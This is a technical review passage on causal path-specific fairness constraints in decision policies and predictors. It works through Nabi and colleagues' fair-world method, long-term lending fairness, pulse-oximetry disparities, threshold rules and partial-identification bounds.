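Decisions add a complication because the designer controls the action but not its consequences. In *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, Nabi and colleagues work through the example of a child-abuse hotline, where S is the family's race, M is its behaviour and circumstances, and A is the decision whether to send a caseworker. Y is now a utility that depends on whether the authorities separate the child from its family and whether the child is hospitalised.

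Race can distort a policy in two ways. Retrospective bias lies in the historical data. If screeners used to investigate one group more readily, a policy learned from their records may inherit the pattern. Prospective bias lies in the new rule itself, which may respond to race in unacceptable ways. Correcting the data or making the rule ignore race can remove one bias and leave the other.

Nabi and colleagues constrain the effect of race on the decision, defined earlier, and its effect on the outcome, E[Y(s, M(s'))] − E[Y(s')]. Both effects include every path from S that does not begin with S → M, so the effect on the outcome includes S → A → Y. Under the assumptions of their graph, the earlier formula for nested averages, with race in place of the action, identifies both effects.

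To estimate the effect on the outcome, they multiply each family's Y by a weight and average the results over all families. The weights are

```
family in group s:     1 / P(s | x)  ×  P(m | s', x) / P(m | s, x)
family in group s':   −1 / P(s' | x)
```

Dividing by P(s | x) makes the families in group s represent everyone with the same background. As in the HIV study, the mediator ratio gives more weight to families whose M is typical of the reference group, here s'. The weighted average is therefore the average outcome with race s and the mediators of group s', minus the average outcome with race s'. Applying the same weights to A instead of Y gives the effect on the decision.

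These weights require models of S and M, but not of the decision or the outcome. Nabi and colleagues fit the models of S and M by maximum likelihood, constraining both effects to be zero or within tolerance, and leave everything else unchanged. This suits the hotline well because the agency cannot control how outcomes arise and wants to search freely among rules for A.

They then assemble a new distribution from the constrained models, which an asterisk marks here, and the unconstrained remainder:

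P(x) · P*(s | x) · P*(m | s, x) · P(a | history) · P(y | a, history)

If there are several decisions, the last two factors repeat for each. Their theorem is that both forbidden effects are zero in this distribution. They take this to hold for any policy P(a | history) and any mechanism P(y | a, history), which would mean that a policy learned from this distribution avoids both kinds of bias.

The drawback is that the policy cannot use a new family's observed race (S) or mediators (M), since these come from the unfair world. One version of the method predicts the value of each action for every combination of S and M, then averages the predictions using the constrained models. Another replaces the family's own S and M with random draws from those models.

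This is a serious loss for the hotline, because the argument for permitting S → M → A was that M may contain real signs of danger to the child. At the first decision, the policy cannot distinguish between two families with the same X, even if only one has a history of violence recorded in M. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019) calls this kind of averaging inefficient and avoids it in prediction tasks by training on old and new cases together.

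### The cost of fairness in two tests

Nabi and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 synthetic cases with two decisions each, using 100 bootstrap replications (resampled versions of the data). The forbidden effect on the outcome was initially 1.918, and they required it to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The table gives the average outcome under each policy.

| Policy | Q-learning | Value search |
|---|---|---|
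| Unconstrained | 7.219 | 7.622 |
| Fair | 6.104 | 6.272 |
| Observed in the data | 4.82 | 4.82 |

The fair policies achieved a little over half of the unconstrained policies' improvement over the observed policy. In a simpler test with one decision, they achieved between 81 and 94 percent of it, depending on the method. The amount of improvement lost to a path constraint therefore varies a great deal with the problem. Some researchers have since objected that causal fairness constraints can leave everyone worse off.

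Value search considers only rules of a fixed form, so it should not beat the best rule of any form. Its higher score suggests that Q-learning's regressions were inaccurate or that value search overestimates its own results. More importantly, Nabi and colleagues report only average outcomes. Because they used synthetic data, they could also have measured how much of the forbidden effects remained when the fair policies were applied to new cases from the unfair world.

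For real data, they returned to COMPAS, using a sample of 5,278 Black and white defendants. S is race, M is prior convictions, and X is age and gender. They treated a score of 7 or more as a decision to detain, which applied to 28.9 percent of the sample. The data include no measure of utility, so they assigned their own values: 1 for releasing someone who does not reoffend, −1 for detaining anyone, and −θ for releasing someone who does reoffend.

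Under this utility, detention is the better choice if a defendant's chance of reoffending exceeds 2/(1 + θ). With θ at 1 or below, no one should be detained. The threshold is 67 percent when θ = 2 and 50 percent when θ = 3. Both the fair and the unconstrained policy would detain fewer people than the COMPAS scores did when θ is between 2 and 3, and more when θ is above 3.

For most values of θ, the fair policy narrows the racial gap in detention relative to the unconstrained policy but doesn't close it. Nabi and colleagues suggest that also constraining the path through prior convictions would narrow it further. But with a single decision, their Q-learning formula averages over race and prior convictions, leaving only age and gender, each with two categories in this analysis. The fair policy can then distinguish at most four groups of defendants, so any remaining gap must come from differences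 in age and gender between the Black and white defendants. Such a rule would be hard to defend because it ignores a defendant's record and relies on gender, which is often a protected attribute itself.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The theorem is too strong if it covers every later policy. If a rule sends a caseworker to every family in group s and to none in group s', the direct effect of race on the decision is 1, whatever the models of S and M. The proof relies on constrained models that bring the effects to zero for the decisions and outcomes in the data, but a new policy changes those decisions. In practice, the averaging rules out this example, because a policy that sees neither S nor M cannot respond to race at the first decision. At later decisions, it can respond to earlier outcomes, which race may have affected.

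There is also a problem with the way the method enforces the constraint on outcomes. Take two groups of equal size whose average outcomes are 2 and 1 whatever anyone decides, and leave X and M out. The effect of race is 1. Now suppose the constrained model puts the first group's share at two thirds, when its true share is one half. The weighted estimate becomes

0.5 × 2 / (2/3) − 0.5 × 1 / (1/3) = 1.5 − 1.5 = 0.

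The constraint appears to hold, but in the constructed distribution the first group still averages 2 and the second still averages 1. Adjusting the model of S changes the weights and can therefore change the estimate, but the effect itself does not depend on that model.

Adjusting the model of M can bring the effect to zero in the constructed distribution, but only if race helps some families and harms others. Suppose race adds 1 point to the outcome of families with M = 1 and subtracts 1 point from that of families with M = 0. If 80 percent of group s' has M = 1, the effect of race is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The effect is zero in a fair world where only 50 percent has M = 1. But the families who call the hotline tomorrow come from a population where the share is 80 percent, so the effect among them is still 0.6 unless the agency's decisions change it.

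Gultchin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Pragmatic Fairness*, make a related criticism. They describe the approach as planning in a "projection" of the real process and note that it puts no constraint on how real outcomes depend on the protected attribute. They start instead from the actions that are available and ask how much disparity those actions can remove. To do this, they write the expected outcome as

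f(s, x) + g(a, s, x) + h(a, x).

The policy cannot affect f, and it can raise h for everyone without regard to S, so the constraint limits the difference between groups in g, where the action's effect depends on the attribute. A company planning a recruitment campaign, for example, cannot change applicants' cultural preferences, but it can choose outreach that works equally well for all groups. This keeps the constraint in the real world but leaves any disparity in f. The split is not unique, because one could put the whole outcome into g. The result therefore depends on how the designer's model divides the outcome into the three parts.

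### Decisions that change the later population

The gap between the training data and the real population matters more when decisions are repeated. Repaying a loan improves a borrower's credit record and defaulting damages it, so a lender's policy helps shape its future applicant pool. *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Hu and Zhang, 2022) extends path constraints to this kind of feedback.

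Hu and Zhang use a graph that repeats over T time steps. The protected attribute S affects applicants' features X₁ at the start. At each step, S and the current features affect the decision, and the current features and decision affect the next step's features. Hu and Zhang limit two kinds of effect. The short-term effect runs along S → Aₜ, directly from the attribute to the decision at each step. The long-term effect runs along S → X₁ → A₁ → X₂ and so on to the last decision, and captures how an initial disadvantage persists or grows through past decisions. The attribute may still affect decisions through features that are legitimate to consider and that decisions do not alter.

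To isolate the long-term effect, they let S take the value s where it affects the initial features and the baseline value s' wherever the policy uses it directly. The chance of approval at the last step is then

Σ P(x₁ | s) · π(a₁ | x₁, s') · P(x₂ | x₁, a₁) · … · π(A_T = 1 | x_T, s'),

summed over all the features and earlier decisions. The long-term effect is this chance minus the chance with s' in the first factor as well.

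The constrained problem is hard to solve directly because the policy π appears at every step of the product, so changing it also changes the population on which it will act. Hu and Zhang turn the limits into penalties and minimize a weighted sum of the prediction error, the long-term effect and the short-term effects. They train a policy, simulate the population it would produce, retrain on that population, and repeat until the policy stops changing.

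Hu and Zhang prove that this procedure converges if decisions change people's features only slightly, and the condition is stricter for longer horizons. They concede that it may be hard to meet in practice, although the procedure converged in their experiments when the feedback was reasonably weak. The policy it converges to is the best response to the population that policy creates, but a different policy might create a better population. They also warn that the result can be less fair than the designer specified, because the penalties allow some violation of the original constraints.

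The paper's main experiment simulates five rounds of bank lending with 5,000 applicants. Three other models treat the data from all rounds as a single static dataset. The table shows how each measure changed from the first round to the fifth.

| Training | Accuracy | Short-term effect | Long-term effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.912 → 0.917 | 0.152 → 0.174 | 0.058 → 0.340 |
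| Equal approval rates | 0.735 → 0.725 | 0.212 → 0.232 | 0.180 → 0.481 |
| Equal approval rates among people who repay | 0.829 → 0.814 | 0.010 → 0.020 | 0.080 → 0.352 |
| Hu and Zhang's method | 0.801 → 0.692 | 0.012 → 0.002 | 0.040 → 0.002 |

Requiring equal approval rates in the old data made the long-term effect worse than it was with no constraint. Hu and Zhang's method nearly eliminated the effect, but by the fifth round it misclassified 31 percent of applicants, compared with 8 percent for the unconstrained model. In a second simulation, which began with Taiwanese credit card records, the long-term effect in the fourth and last round was 0.003 with their method and 0.433 without a constraint. Their method was 68.7 percent accurate, compared with 81.6 percent for the unconstrained model.

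The simulation favours the method by giving the algorithm exact knowledge of how loans change applicants' finances, which a real lender would have to learn from data. It also makes the task harder, because one group's finances improve by 1.0 in every round whatever the lender does, and the other's by only 0.2. As the groups drift apart, a policy that keeps approvals equal has to ignore more and more information about who will repay, which probably explains much of the fall in accuracy. Even if approvals are equal in the fifth round, the gap in wealth between the groups can be wide.

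Later work addresses several of these problems. *Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models* (2024) describes training a neural network on historical records to learn the dynamics, then training the policy on data the network generates. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, report that the two kinds of constraint conflict, since forbidding any direct effect of the attribute on decisions can impede long-term fairness. If one group starts out behind, a lender who must treat applicants with equal finances equally may have no way to close the gap.

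Lear and Zhang focus on how much people's qualifications improve, rather than on decisions. They compare the policy with a baseline that always refuses, and divide the difference in improvement between groups into three parts: the policy's direct effect, its delayed effect through later changes in people's circumstances, and a remainder due to the environment alone. A designer can then see how much of a long-term gap the policy causes.

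A constraint cannot cover a path that is missing from the graph. In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier work, including Hu and Zhang's framework, leaves out the effect of decisions on who applies. In their lending simulator, members of a group that the lender keeps rejecting gradually stop applying. When the lender aimed for equal approval rates among creditworthy applicants, 15 to 26 percent of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When it aimed for equal wealth, nearly everyone received a loan, the wealth gap closed, and the lender earned two thirds of the maximum profit. Palit and colleagues do not use path-specific effects, but their result is relevant to choosing a constraint because a limit on decisions may miss a disparity that a limit on outcomes would catch.

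### Pulse oximeters in intensive care

Simulations cannot show how large a forbidden effect is in real decisions. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, estimate one for the pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen through the skin and tends to give readings that are too high for patients with dark skin. A dangerously low oxygen level can then look normal, and doctors may delay treatment.

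Zhang and colleagues ask how much of the effect of race on invasive ventilation runs through oximetry. V stands for the oximetry variables: the device's reading, the more accurate value from an arterial blood sample, and the discrepancy between the two. W stands for other measurements after admission, such as laboratory results and vital signs. With s for Black patients and s' for white patients, the effect is

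E[Y(s)] − E[Y(s, V(s', W(s)))].

In the second term, everything is as it would be for a Black patient, except that V responds to race as it would for a white patient with the same W. Zhang and colleagues estimated this difference in two databases: eICU, with 37,222 admissions to hospitals across the United States, and MIMIC-IV, with 4,897 admissions to one hospital in Boston.

| Outcome | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
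|---|---|---|
| Share of patients ventilated, percentage points | −0.21 (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Duration of ventilation, hours | +2.3 (2.2 to 2.5) | +7.4 (6.9 to 7.9) |

Oximetry thus made almost no difference to whether Black patients received ventilation, but was associated with longer ventilation once they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may draw on enough other information when deciding whether to ventilate. They also show that the choice of paths matters, because leaving W out of the analysis, as some earlier research did, can exaggerate the disparity or reverse its direction.

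The 95 percent intervals are surprisingly narrow for a database of under 5,000 admissions, especially those for ventilation times. They may describe the precision of an average over 500 resampled datasets instead of the uncertainty of the estimate itself. The estimated effect also reflects more than device error, because V includes the true oxygen level in the blood. If Black and white patients with similar W differ in how ill their lungs are, that difference contributes to the effect.

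The analysis also assumes that V and W have no hidden common cause. This is doubtful in intensive care, where the same lung disease can lower a patient's oxygen level and disturb their laboratory results and breathing rate. Zhang and colleagues adjust for age, gender and general measures of illness before admission, but these may not capture the lung disease. They also include only patients with an arterial blood sample taken soon after an oximeter reading. The data would therefore omit patients whose doctors skipped the blood test because of a falsely high reading, and these are the patients the device might harm most.

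If the estimates are roughly right, current practice in both databases would already satisfy a limit of half a percentage point on the effect of race, through oximetry, on who receives ventilation. But limiting the corresponding effect on the duration of ventilation to one hour would require doctors to change how they decide when to end it.

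## 2019 to 2024: exact solutions of the constrained problem

The fair-world method learns a policy in an altered population, which requires discarding some of what the decision maker knows about each case. Neither step is necessary for a single yes-or-no decision, because the constrained problem then has an exact solution in the real population, and deriving it takes a few lines.

### The threshold rule

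Suppose that not acting is the baseline, and let π(x) be the probability that the policy acts on a case with features x. The gain τ(x) is the average total effect of acting on such cases, and δ(x) is the average effect along the forbidden paths. The policy's value and forbidden effect are then

V(π) = V₀ + E[π(X) · τ(X)]

F(π) = E[π(X) · δ(X)],

where V₀ is the value of never acting. Both are linear in the policy: doubling the chance of acting on some group of cases doubles what that group adds to each. To maximize V(π) subject to F(π) ≤ ε, one charges a price λ for every unit of forbidden effect and maximizes

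V(π) − λ · F(π) = V₀ + E[π(X) · (τ(X) − λδ(X))].

Each kind of case has its own term in this average, so π(x) can be chosen separately for each x. The best policy acts when τ(x) is greater than λδ(x) and doesn't when it is smaller. If the unconstrained policy already meets the limit, λ is zero. Otherwise, one raises λ until the forbidden effect falls to ε.

When the two sides are equal, the policy may have to randomize. *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death* (2026) gives such a rule for a limit on survival that treats cases exactly at the threshold with whatever probability makes the constraint hold with equality. If hardly any cases lie at the threshold, the policy does not need to randomize.

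*Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs* (Kalashnov, Munro and colleagues, 2021) solves the same problem with a budget in place of the path constraint. Suppose long-stay patients need 20 days of intensive care, which raises their chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and short-stay patients need 5 days, which raises theirs by 5 points. A hospital with 100 beds saves 0.5 lives a day if it admits only long-stay patients and 1 life a day if it admits only short-stay patients. The best rule therefore ranks patients by expected gain per unit of expected cost and admits them in that order until the budget runs out.

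Kalashnov and colleagues assume that treating someone always has a positive expected cost, but a forbidden effect can be negative. One group's losses can then offset another's gains under the cap, as in the earlier example with two groups of users. The threshold rule may even select people whom the action harms overall. If a message lowers the outcome by half a point for some users, entirely through persuasion, then τ(x) and δ(x) are both −0.5, and the rule selects those users whenever λ exceeds 1. A designer can prevent this by counting δ(x) as zero wherever it is negative.

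A path constraint also requires more of the data than a budget constraint does. A randomized trial that records costs identifies the gain and cost for each kind of patient, but it does not by itself identify δ(x).

### λ as a price

With more than two actions, the rule picks the action with the highest V(a) − λF(a). The three messages score 1.8, 4.8 − 2.0λ and 2.6, so messages 1 and 2 tie when

λ = (4.8 − 2.6) / 2.0 = 1.1.

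This matches the rate at which the value rose with ε in the earlier calculation. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) interprets such a multiplier as a price. If the designer values avoiding one unit of the effect that passes through persuasion at more than 1.1 points, the limit is too loose.

The designer always shows message 1 when the price is below 1.1 and always shows message 2 when it is above 1.1. At exactly 1.1, any mixture of the two scores the same, so the price alone does not determine the policy, and the limit is needed to select a mixture. The mediator-dependent costs of Dolmatov and colleagues are fixed prices of this sort. Their framework switches messages at a penalty of 4.4 points per persuaded user, which is the same price in different units, because each persuaded user adds 4 points and 4 × 1.1 = 4.4.

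*Policy learning under constraint* learns a constrained policy from data. It fits a policy for each penalty weight on a list, discards the policies that exceed the limit, and keeps the one with the highest estimated value. If every candidate exceeds the limit, it returns a policy that treats no one. The fitted policies raise the probability of treatment smoothly with the estimated benefit, which makes them easier to optimize than policies with a sharp threshold. The limit applies to the extra risk of an adverse event, and the method assumes that treatment never lowers this risk. Applying the method to a forbidden effect instead of an adverse event would require dropping that assumption wherever δ(x) changes sign.

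*Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (2025) derives the same kind of threshold for a cap on the share of people harmed. These recent policies limit budgets, deaths, adverse events or harm rates rather than path-specific effects, but the threshold rule only requires the limited quantity to be linear in the policy.

### Limiting how decisions respond to an attribute

The rule also works when the forbidden path runs from a protected attribute to the decision. At the child-abuse hotline, let π(s, m, x) be the chance of a visit to a family with race s, mediators m and background x. The direct effect of race on the decision, as Nabi and colleagues define it, is

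F(π) = Σ [π(s, m, x) − π(s', m, x)] · P(m | s', x) · P(x), summed over all m and x.

The policy appears only in the square bracket, where it is multiplied by quantities it cannot affect, so F(π) is linear in π. F(π) is also the average of D · π over all families, where D is the weight that Nabi and colleagues give each family when they estimate the effect. This weight is 1/P(s | x) times the mediator ratio in group s, and −1/P(s' | x) in group s'. D is called the constraint gradient because it measures how much the forbidden effect changes when the treatment of each kind of family changes. The best policy sends a caseworker when τ(s, m, x) exceeds λD. λ can have either sign, since a designer may need to reduce a gap in either direction. Unlike the fair-world policy, this one can use everything the screener knows, including a history of violence recorded in M.

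With several decisions, the problem is no longer linear because probabilities from different stages multiply. Suppose a policy acts with probability p₁ at one stage and p₂ at the next, and a forbidden effect of 1 point arises only if it acts both times. The expected forbidden effect is then p₁ × p₂. Policies that always act at one stage and never at the other have no forbidden effect. But the policy halfway between these two acts half the time at each stage, and its forbidden effect is 0.25. An algorithm that improves a policy in small steps may therefore be unable to get from one allowed policy to a better one.

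In *Fairness with Dynamics*, Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019) restore linearity by optimizing over how often each state-action pair occurs. In the example, averaging these frequencies for the two allowed policies amounts to tossing a coin once to choose a policy and then following it to the end, which keeps the forbidden effect at zero. The reward and the fairness constraint are both linear in the frequencies, so a computer can find the exact optimum efficiently. The method requires a finite number of states, known dynamics and an attribute that doesn't change. Wen and colleagues prove that the best policy may have to randomize and that some problems have no policy that satisfies the constraint.

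They state that the method extends to path-specific fairness. The method suits constraints that compare the average outcomes of two real groups. The long-term effect that Hu and Zhang limit is harder to handle because it involves running one policy in both a real and a hypothetical population. Requiring the policy to be the same in both reintroduces the products.

### Turning the constraint into a parameter

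Much of the work on exact solutions concerns predictions rather than decisions. Predicting in a fair world requires maximizing a likelihood under a constraint that is a complicated function of several models, and software may not find the best solution. In *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (posted in 2019, published in 2022), Nabi and colleagues rewrite the outcome model so that the forbidden effect is one of its parameters.

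For example, suppose the average outcome is 1 + 2s + 3m + s·m, where s and m are each 0 or 1, and half of group 0 has m = 1. Changing s from 0 to 1 while keeping group 0's mediator values raises the average by 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, which is the direct effect. Deleting the term 2s would still leave a direct effect of 0.5 from the interaction s·m.

Nabi and colleagues collect the terms that involve m into f(s, m) = 3m + s·m. They then subtract the average of f over group 0's mediators, f̄(s) = 1.5 + 0.5s, and add it back to the rest of the model:

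E[Y | s, m] = [f(s, m) − f̄(s)] + w₀ + w·s, with w₀ = 2.5 and w = 2.5.

The term in square brackets averages to zero over group 0's mediators for either value of s, so w is exactly the direct effect. Fixing w at zero imposes the constraint, and everything else can then be fitted by ordinary maximum likelihood. The theorem covers any identified path-specific effect that includes the direct path.

They also propose a hybrid method that gives each person in the data an adjustable weight, so the distribution of background characteristics can change too. The table shows averages over 100 repetitions with 5,000 simulated records.

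| Method | Direct effect in the fitted model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.19 | 1.00 |
| Earlier fair-world method | 0.05 | 3.50 |
| Effect as a parameter | 0.00 | 3.38 |
| Hybrid weights | 0.02 | 1.17 |
| Both | 0.00 | 1.57 |

Rewriting the model made it easier to fit but hardly more accurate, because it still averages over the features whose distribution the constraint has altered. The hybrid methods use all the features and appear to remove the effect with almost no loss of accuracy, but a formula published two years later can be used to show that this result is wrong.

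### A formula for the constrained prediction

Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues (2024) developed a general theory of constrained prediction in *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models*. For each value of λ, they seek the predictor that minimizes error plus λ times the constrained quantity. As λ changes, these predictors trace a path from the unconstrained solution to the constrained one. Nabi and Benkeser (2024) derived this path for constraints on path-specific effects in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*.

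Let ψ₀ be the most accurate predictor without a constraint, and Θ the forbidden effect of the attribute on its predictions. For any predictor ψ, the forbidden effect is the average of D · ψ, just as it was for a policy. With squared error, the best predictor at a given λ satisfies

2(ψ − ψ₀) + λD = 0, so ψ = ψ₀ − λD/2.

The forbidden effect of this predictor is Θ − λσ²(D)/2, where σ²(D) is the mean of D squared. Setting it to zero gives λ = 2Θ/σ²(D), and therefore

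ψ* = ψ₀ − Θ · D / σ²(D).

The mean squared change in the predictions is Θ²/σ²(D).

Suppose, for example, that the constraint forbids any effect of group membership, that Θ = 0.75, and that everyone is equally likely to belong to either group. D is then 2 in group 1 and −2 in group 0, and σ²(D) is 4. Predictions fall by 0.75 × 2/4 = 0.375 in group 1 and rise by 0.375 in group 0, so the mean squared change is 0.141. Using group 0's predictions for everyone would also remove the effect, but would double the mean squared change.

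The formula also gives a lower bound on the error in the earlier simulation. The published equations for the simulated data imply that σ²(D) is about 5.2, so removing a direct effect of 2.19 adds about 0.9 to the unavoidable error of 1.0. A predictor with no direct effect in the real population therefore cannot have an error much below 1.9. The hybrid methods have errors of 1.17 and 1.57, measured against outcomes from that population, so they can meet the constraint only in the reweighted population. By the same calculation, the predictor with an error of 1.17 retains more than half of the original direct effect in the real population.

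For yes-or-no outcomes, the squared-error formula can push a predicted probability below 0 or above 1. Nabi and Benkeser therefore also solve the problem for cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for probabilities. For each value of λ, every prediction is the solution of a quadratic equation, and one searches for the λ that makes the forbidden effect zero. The correction shrinks as a prediction approaches 0 or 1.

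### Why rare cases change most

The corrections are uneven when group membership depends on other characteristics. In one of Nabi and Benkeser's examples, a characteristic x is evenly distributed between −2 and 2. Group 1's share of the population rises with x from 12 to 88 percent, and predictions for group 1 are 0.75 higher than for group 0 at every x. At x = −2, where group 1 is rare, the formula lowers predictions for group 1 by 1.12 and raises those for group 0 by only 0.15.

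Changing the predictions for a rare kind of person reduces accuracy only slightly because few people are affected. But the effect of group membership compares what would happen if everyone with x = −2 were in group 1 with what would happen if they were all in group 0. The few real members of group 1 with x = −2 represent everyone with that value in the first case, so changing their predictions has a large influence on the constraint. The same can happen with mediators. If a mediator value is common in group 0 but rare in group 1, the group 1 members who have it receive the largest corrections.

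In the example, the effect is zero only on average. Group 1's lead of 0.75 at x = −2 turns into a deficit of 0.52, while at x = 0 it still leads by 0.22. Nabi and Benkeser acknowledge that the correction affects some people much more than others, and suggest that constraints within groups of similar people may sometimes be more suitable. Here, such a constraint would remove the gap at every x, which amounts to predicting from x alone, and would increase the mean squared change only from 0.100 to 0.107.

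### What the robust estimator protects

In practice, one has to estimate Θ and D from data. Nabi and Benkeser consider a graph with two mediators, M and L, in which M affects L. They forbid the direct effect and the effect through L alone, and permit the paths through M. Their triply robust estimator of Θ uses three sets of models: one for the attribute, one for M, and a pair for L and the outcome. Like the value-search estimate in the HIV study, it works if any two of the three sets are correctly specified.

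The robust estimator can correctly estimate the forbidden effect in the data even when the outcome model is wrong, but the constraint may still be violated. Suppose the true effect is 0.75, but a flawed outcome model makes predictions with an effect of only 0.5. The estimator gives 0.75, and subtracting that much leaves the predictions with an effect of −0.25. Satisfying the constraint requires subtracting the effect in the predictions themselves, 0.5 here, even if those predictions are wrong. D must also be right, which requires correct models of the attribute and of M.

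Nabi and Benkeser tested this on 1,000 simulated datasets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,600 records. With correct models, every version of the method approached the lowest possible error and a forbidden effect of zero as the data grew. When they misspecified the outcome model, no version reached the lowest error. The versions that computed Θ from the flawed predictions still removed the effect in large samples. A simple weighting estimator did not, and with the triply robust estimator the effect seemed to settle above zero. The triply robust estimator also had no advantage in a test with 100 background variables, where two less robust estimators did best in small samples.

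### From constrained predictions to constrained decisions

People use most predictions to make decisions, often by comparing a score with a threshold. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give the example of a company that used to hire 49 percent of female applicants and 51 percent of male ones. An accurate model gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man 0.51. If the company hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women, and the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100. They divide the gap in decisions along each causal path into a part already present in the scores and a part that the threshold adds. The added part is negative when the threshold narrows the gap.

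Even completely removing the forbidden effect from the scores may not help. For example, suppose a firm has four equally common kinds of applicant, who differ in group and in a characteristic x unrelated to group. Any effect of group membership is forbidden, and the firm hires applicants whose predicted chance of success is at least 0.5.

| Applicant | Unconstrained prediction | Constrained prediction | Decision with either prediction |
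|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, x = 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Hire |
| Group 1, x = 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Hire |
| Group 0, x = 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Hire |
| Group 0, x = 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Reject |

The unconstrained predictions average 0.7 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 0, so Θ = 0.2 and the squared-error formula moves every prediction by 0.1, which brings the average in both groups to 0.6. But the firm's decisions don't change, and it still hires everyone in group 1 and half of group 0.

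To constrain its decisions, the firm should keep the unconstrained predictions and apply the threshold rule to them. If a successful hire gains half a point and an unsuccessful one loses half a point, the expected gain from hiring someone is their predicted chance of success minus 0.5. Hiring half of group 1 at random equalizes the hiring rates with the smallest loss, reducing the average gain per applicant from 0.175 to 0.125. The corresponding Lagrange multiplier is λ = 0.1, and the cut-offs are 0.7 for group 1 and 0.3 for group 0. An employer might not be free to use these cut-offs, because in the United States the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cut-off scores on employment tests for people of different races or sexes.

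## 2019 onward: constraints on average effects that the data only bound

The threshold rule needs a single value for the forbidden effect, but the data may only narrow it to a range. This can happen because of a recanting witness, a hidden common cause of the mediator and the outcome, or selection, where the records cover only some people, such as those who applied for a loan. In each case, a designer can still compute bounds, the lowest and highest effects among the causal models that fit the data, but then has to decide what to do if the limit falls between them.

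### Response types

*PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a general method for computing such bounds when every variable has finitely many values. The method can allow hidden causes of any kind because a hidden cause matters only through how it makes a variable respond to its direct causes, and the number of possible responses is finite. For example, if X affects Y and both are 0 or 1, a person's Y is always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. These four possibilities are the response types of Y. Whatever the hidden causes are, a causal model can be described by the share of the population with each combination of response types.

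The bounds then take three steps.

1. Express every observed frequency as a sum of shares. The people with X = 1 and Y = 1, for instance, are those whose types produce these values.
2. Express the forbidden effect in terms of the same shares. A person's types fix both their real outcome and their outcome in the nested counterfactual, so each combination of types contributes a known amount.
3. Among all the sets of shares that reproduce the observed frequencies, find the smallest and the largest effect.

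The frequencies and the effect are linear in the shares, so step 3 is a linear program, which a computer can solve exactly. Every model that fits the data corresponds to some set of shares, so no tighter bounds are possible without further assumptions.

The earlier example of a recanting witness is small enough to solve by hand. Two thirds of people have R = 1 under action 0, and one third have R = 1 under action 1. Let q be the share of people for whom action 1 raises R from 0 to 1. Then 1/3 − q of people have R = 0 under both actions, 1/3 − q have R = 1 under both, and 1/3 + q have R = 1 only under action 0. Since no share can be negative, q lies between 0 and 1/3.

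In that example, M equals R, and Y is 1 if R is 1, M is 1, or a fair coin lands heads. Along A → R → M → Y, action 1 raises the chance of Y = 1 only for the people counted in q, from one half to 1. The effect is q/2, so it lies between 0 and 1/6. It equals 0 in one of the two models that no experiment could tell apart and 1/6 in the other.

*PC-Fairness* turns the bounds into a test with three possible results. If both bounds are within the tolerance, the constraint holds. If the whole range is outside the tolerance, the constraint fails. Otherwise, the data do not determine whether it holds. In the example, the constraint holds at a tolerance of 0.2 and is undecided at 0.1.

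A yes-or-no variable has 4 response types if it has one yes-or-no cause, 16 if it has two, 256 with three and 65,536 with four. But Wu and colleagues point out that only the variables responsible for the identification problem need types. These are the recanting witness or, if there is a hidden common cause, the variables which that cause affects.

### How tight the bounds are

Wu and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with a protected attribute, two other characteristics and a decision. In one dataset, the only obstacle to identifying the effect was a recanting witness. The true effect along the chosen paths was 0.1793, and the method bounded it between 0.1772 and 0.1836, compared with −0.2605 and 0.2656 for an earlier method. With a tolerance of 0.1, the new bounds are enough to prove a violation because both exceed the tolerance, while the earlier bounds are too wide to settle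 the question.

The bounds were useless on the other dataset, which had a hidden common cause. Wu and colleagues computed them for four groups of people, defined by the protected attribute and the two other characteristics. In one group, the true effect was 0.1507 and the bounds ran from −0.4548 to 0.5452. All four ranges are exactly 1 wide. The effect is a difference between two probabilities, and only one can be computed from the data, so a width of 1 means the other could be anything from 0 to 1.

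The bounds differ in width between the datasets partly because the tight ones were for an average over the whole population, and effects within narrow groups are harder to bound tightly. Even the tight bounds were computed as if the observed frequencies were exact, so with a small sample, a range as narrow as 0.0064 would need a margin for sampling error.

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, replace the linear program with random sampling. Their algorithm draws many models that fit the data and reports the range containing the middle 95 percent of the effects. They applied it to the COMPAS risk scores, counting a score above 5 as high. The effect of being male on the chance of a high score, through prior convictions and the severity of the charge, lay between −5.8 and 17.4 percentage points. A designer could not tell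 from this range whether the scores already met a cap of 5 percentage points on the effect.

A range covering the middle 95 percent of sampled values is less cautious than a true bound because it excludes models that also fit the data. How often the algorithm draws those models depends partly on its starting assumptions. Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest sampled values to approximate the worst case.

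Their result for race depends heavily on the graph. They inferred the graph from the data with the help of an algorithm, and it contains no causal path from race to the score. The effect of race along every path is therefore zero by assumption, and any constraint on these effects holds automatically. Yet Black defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. Under this graph, hidden common causes account for the entire gap.

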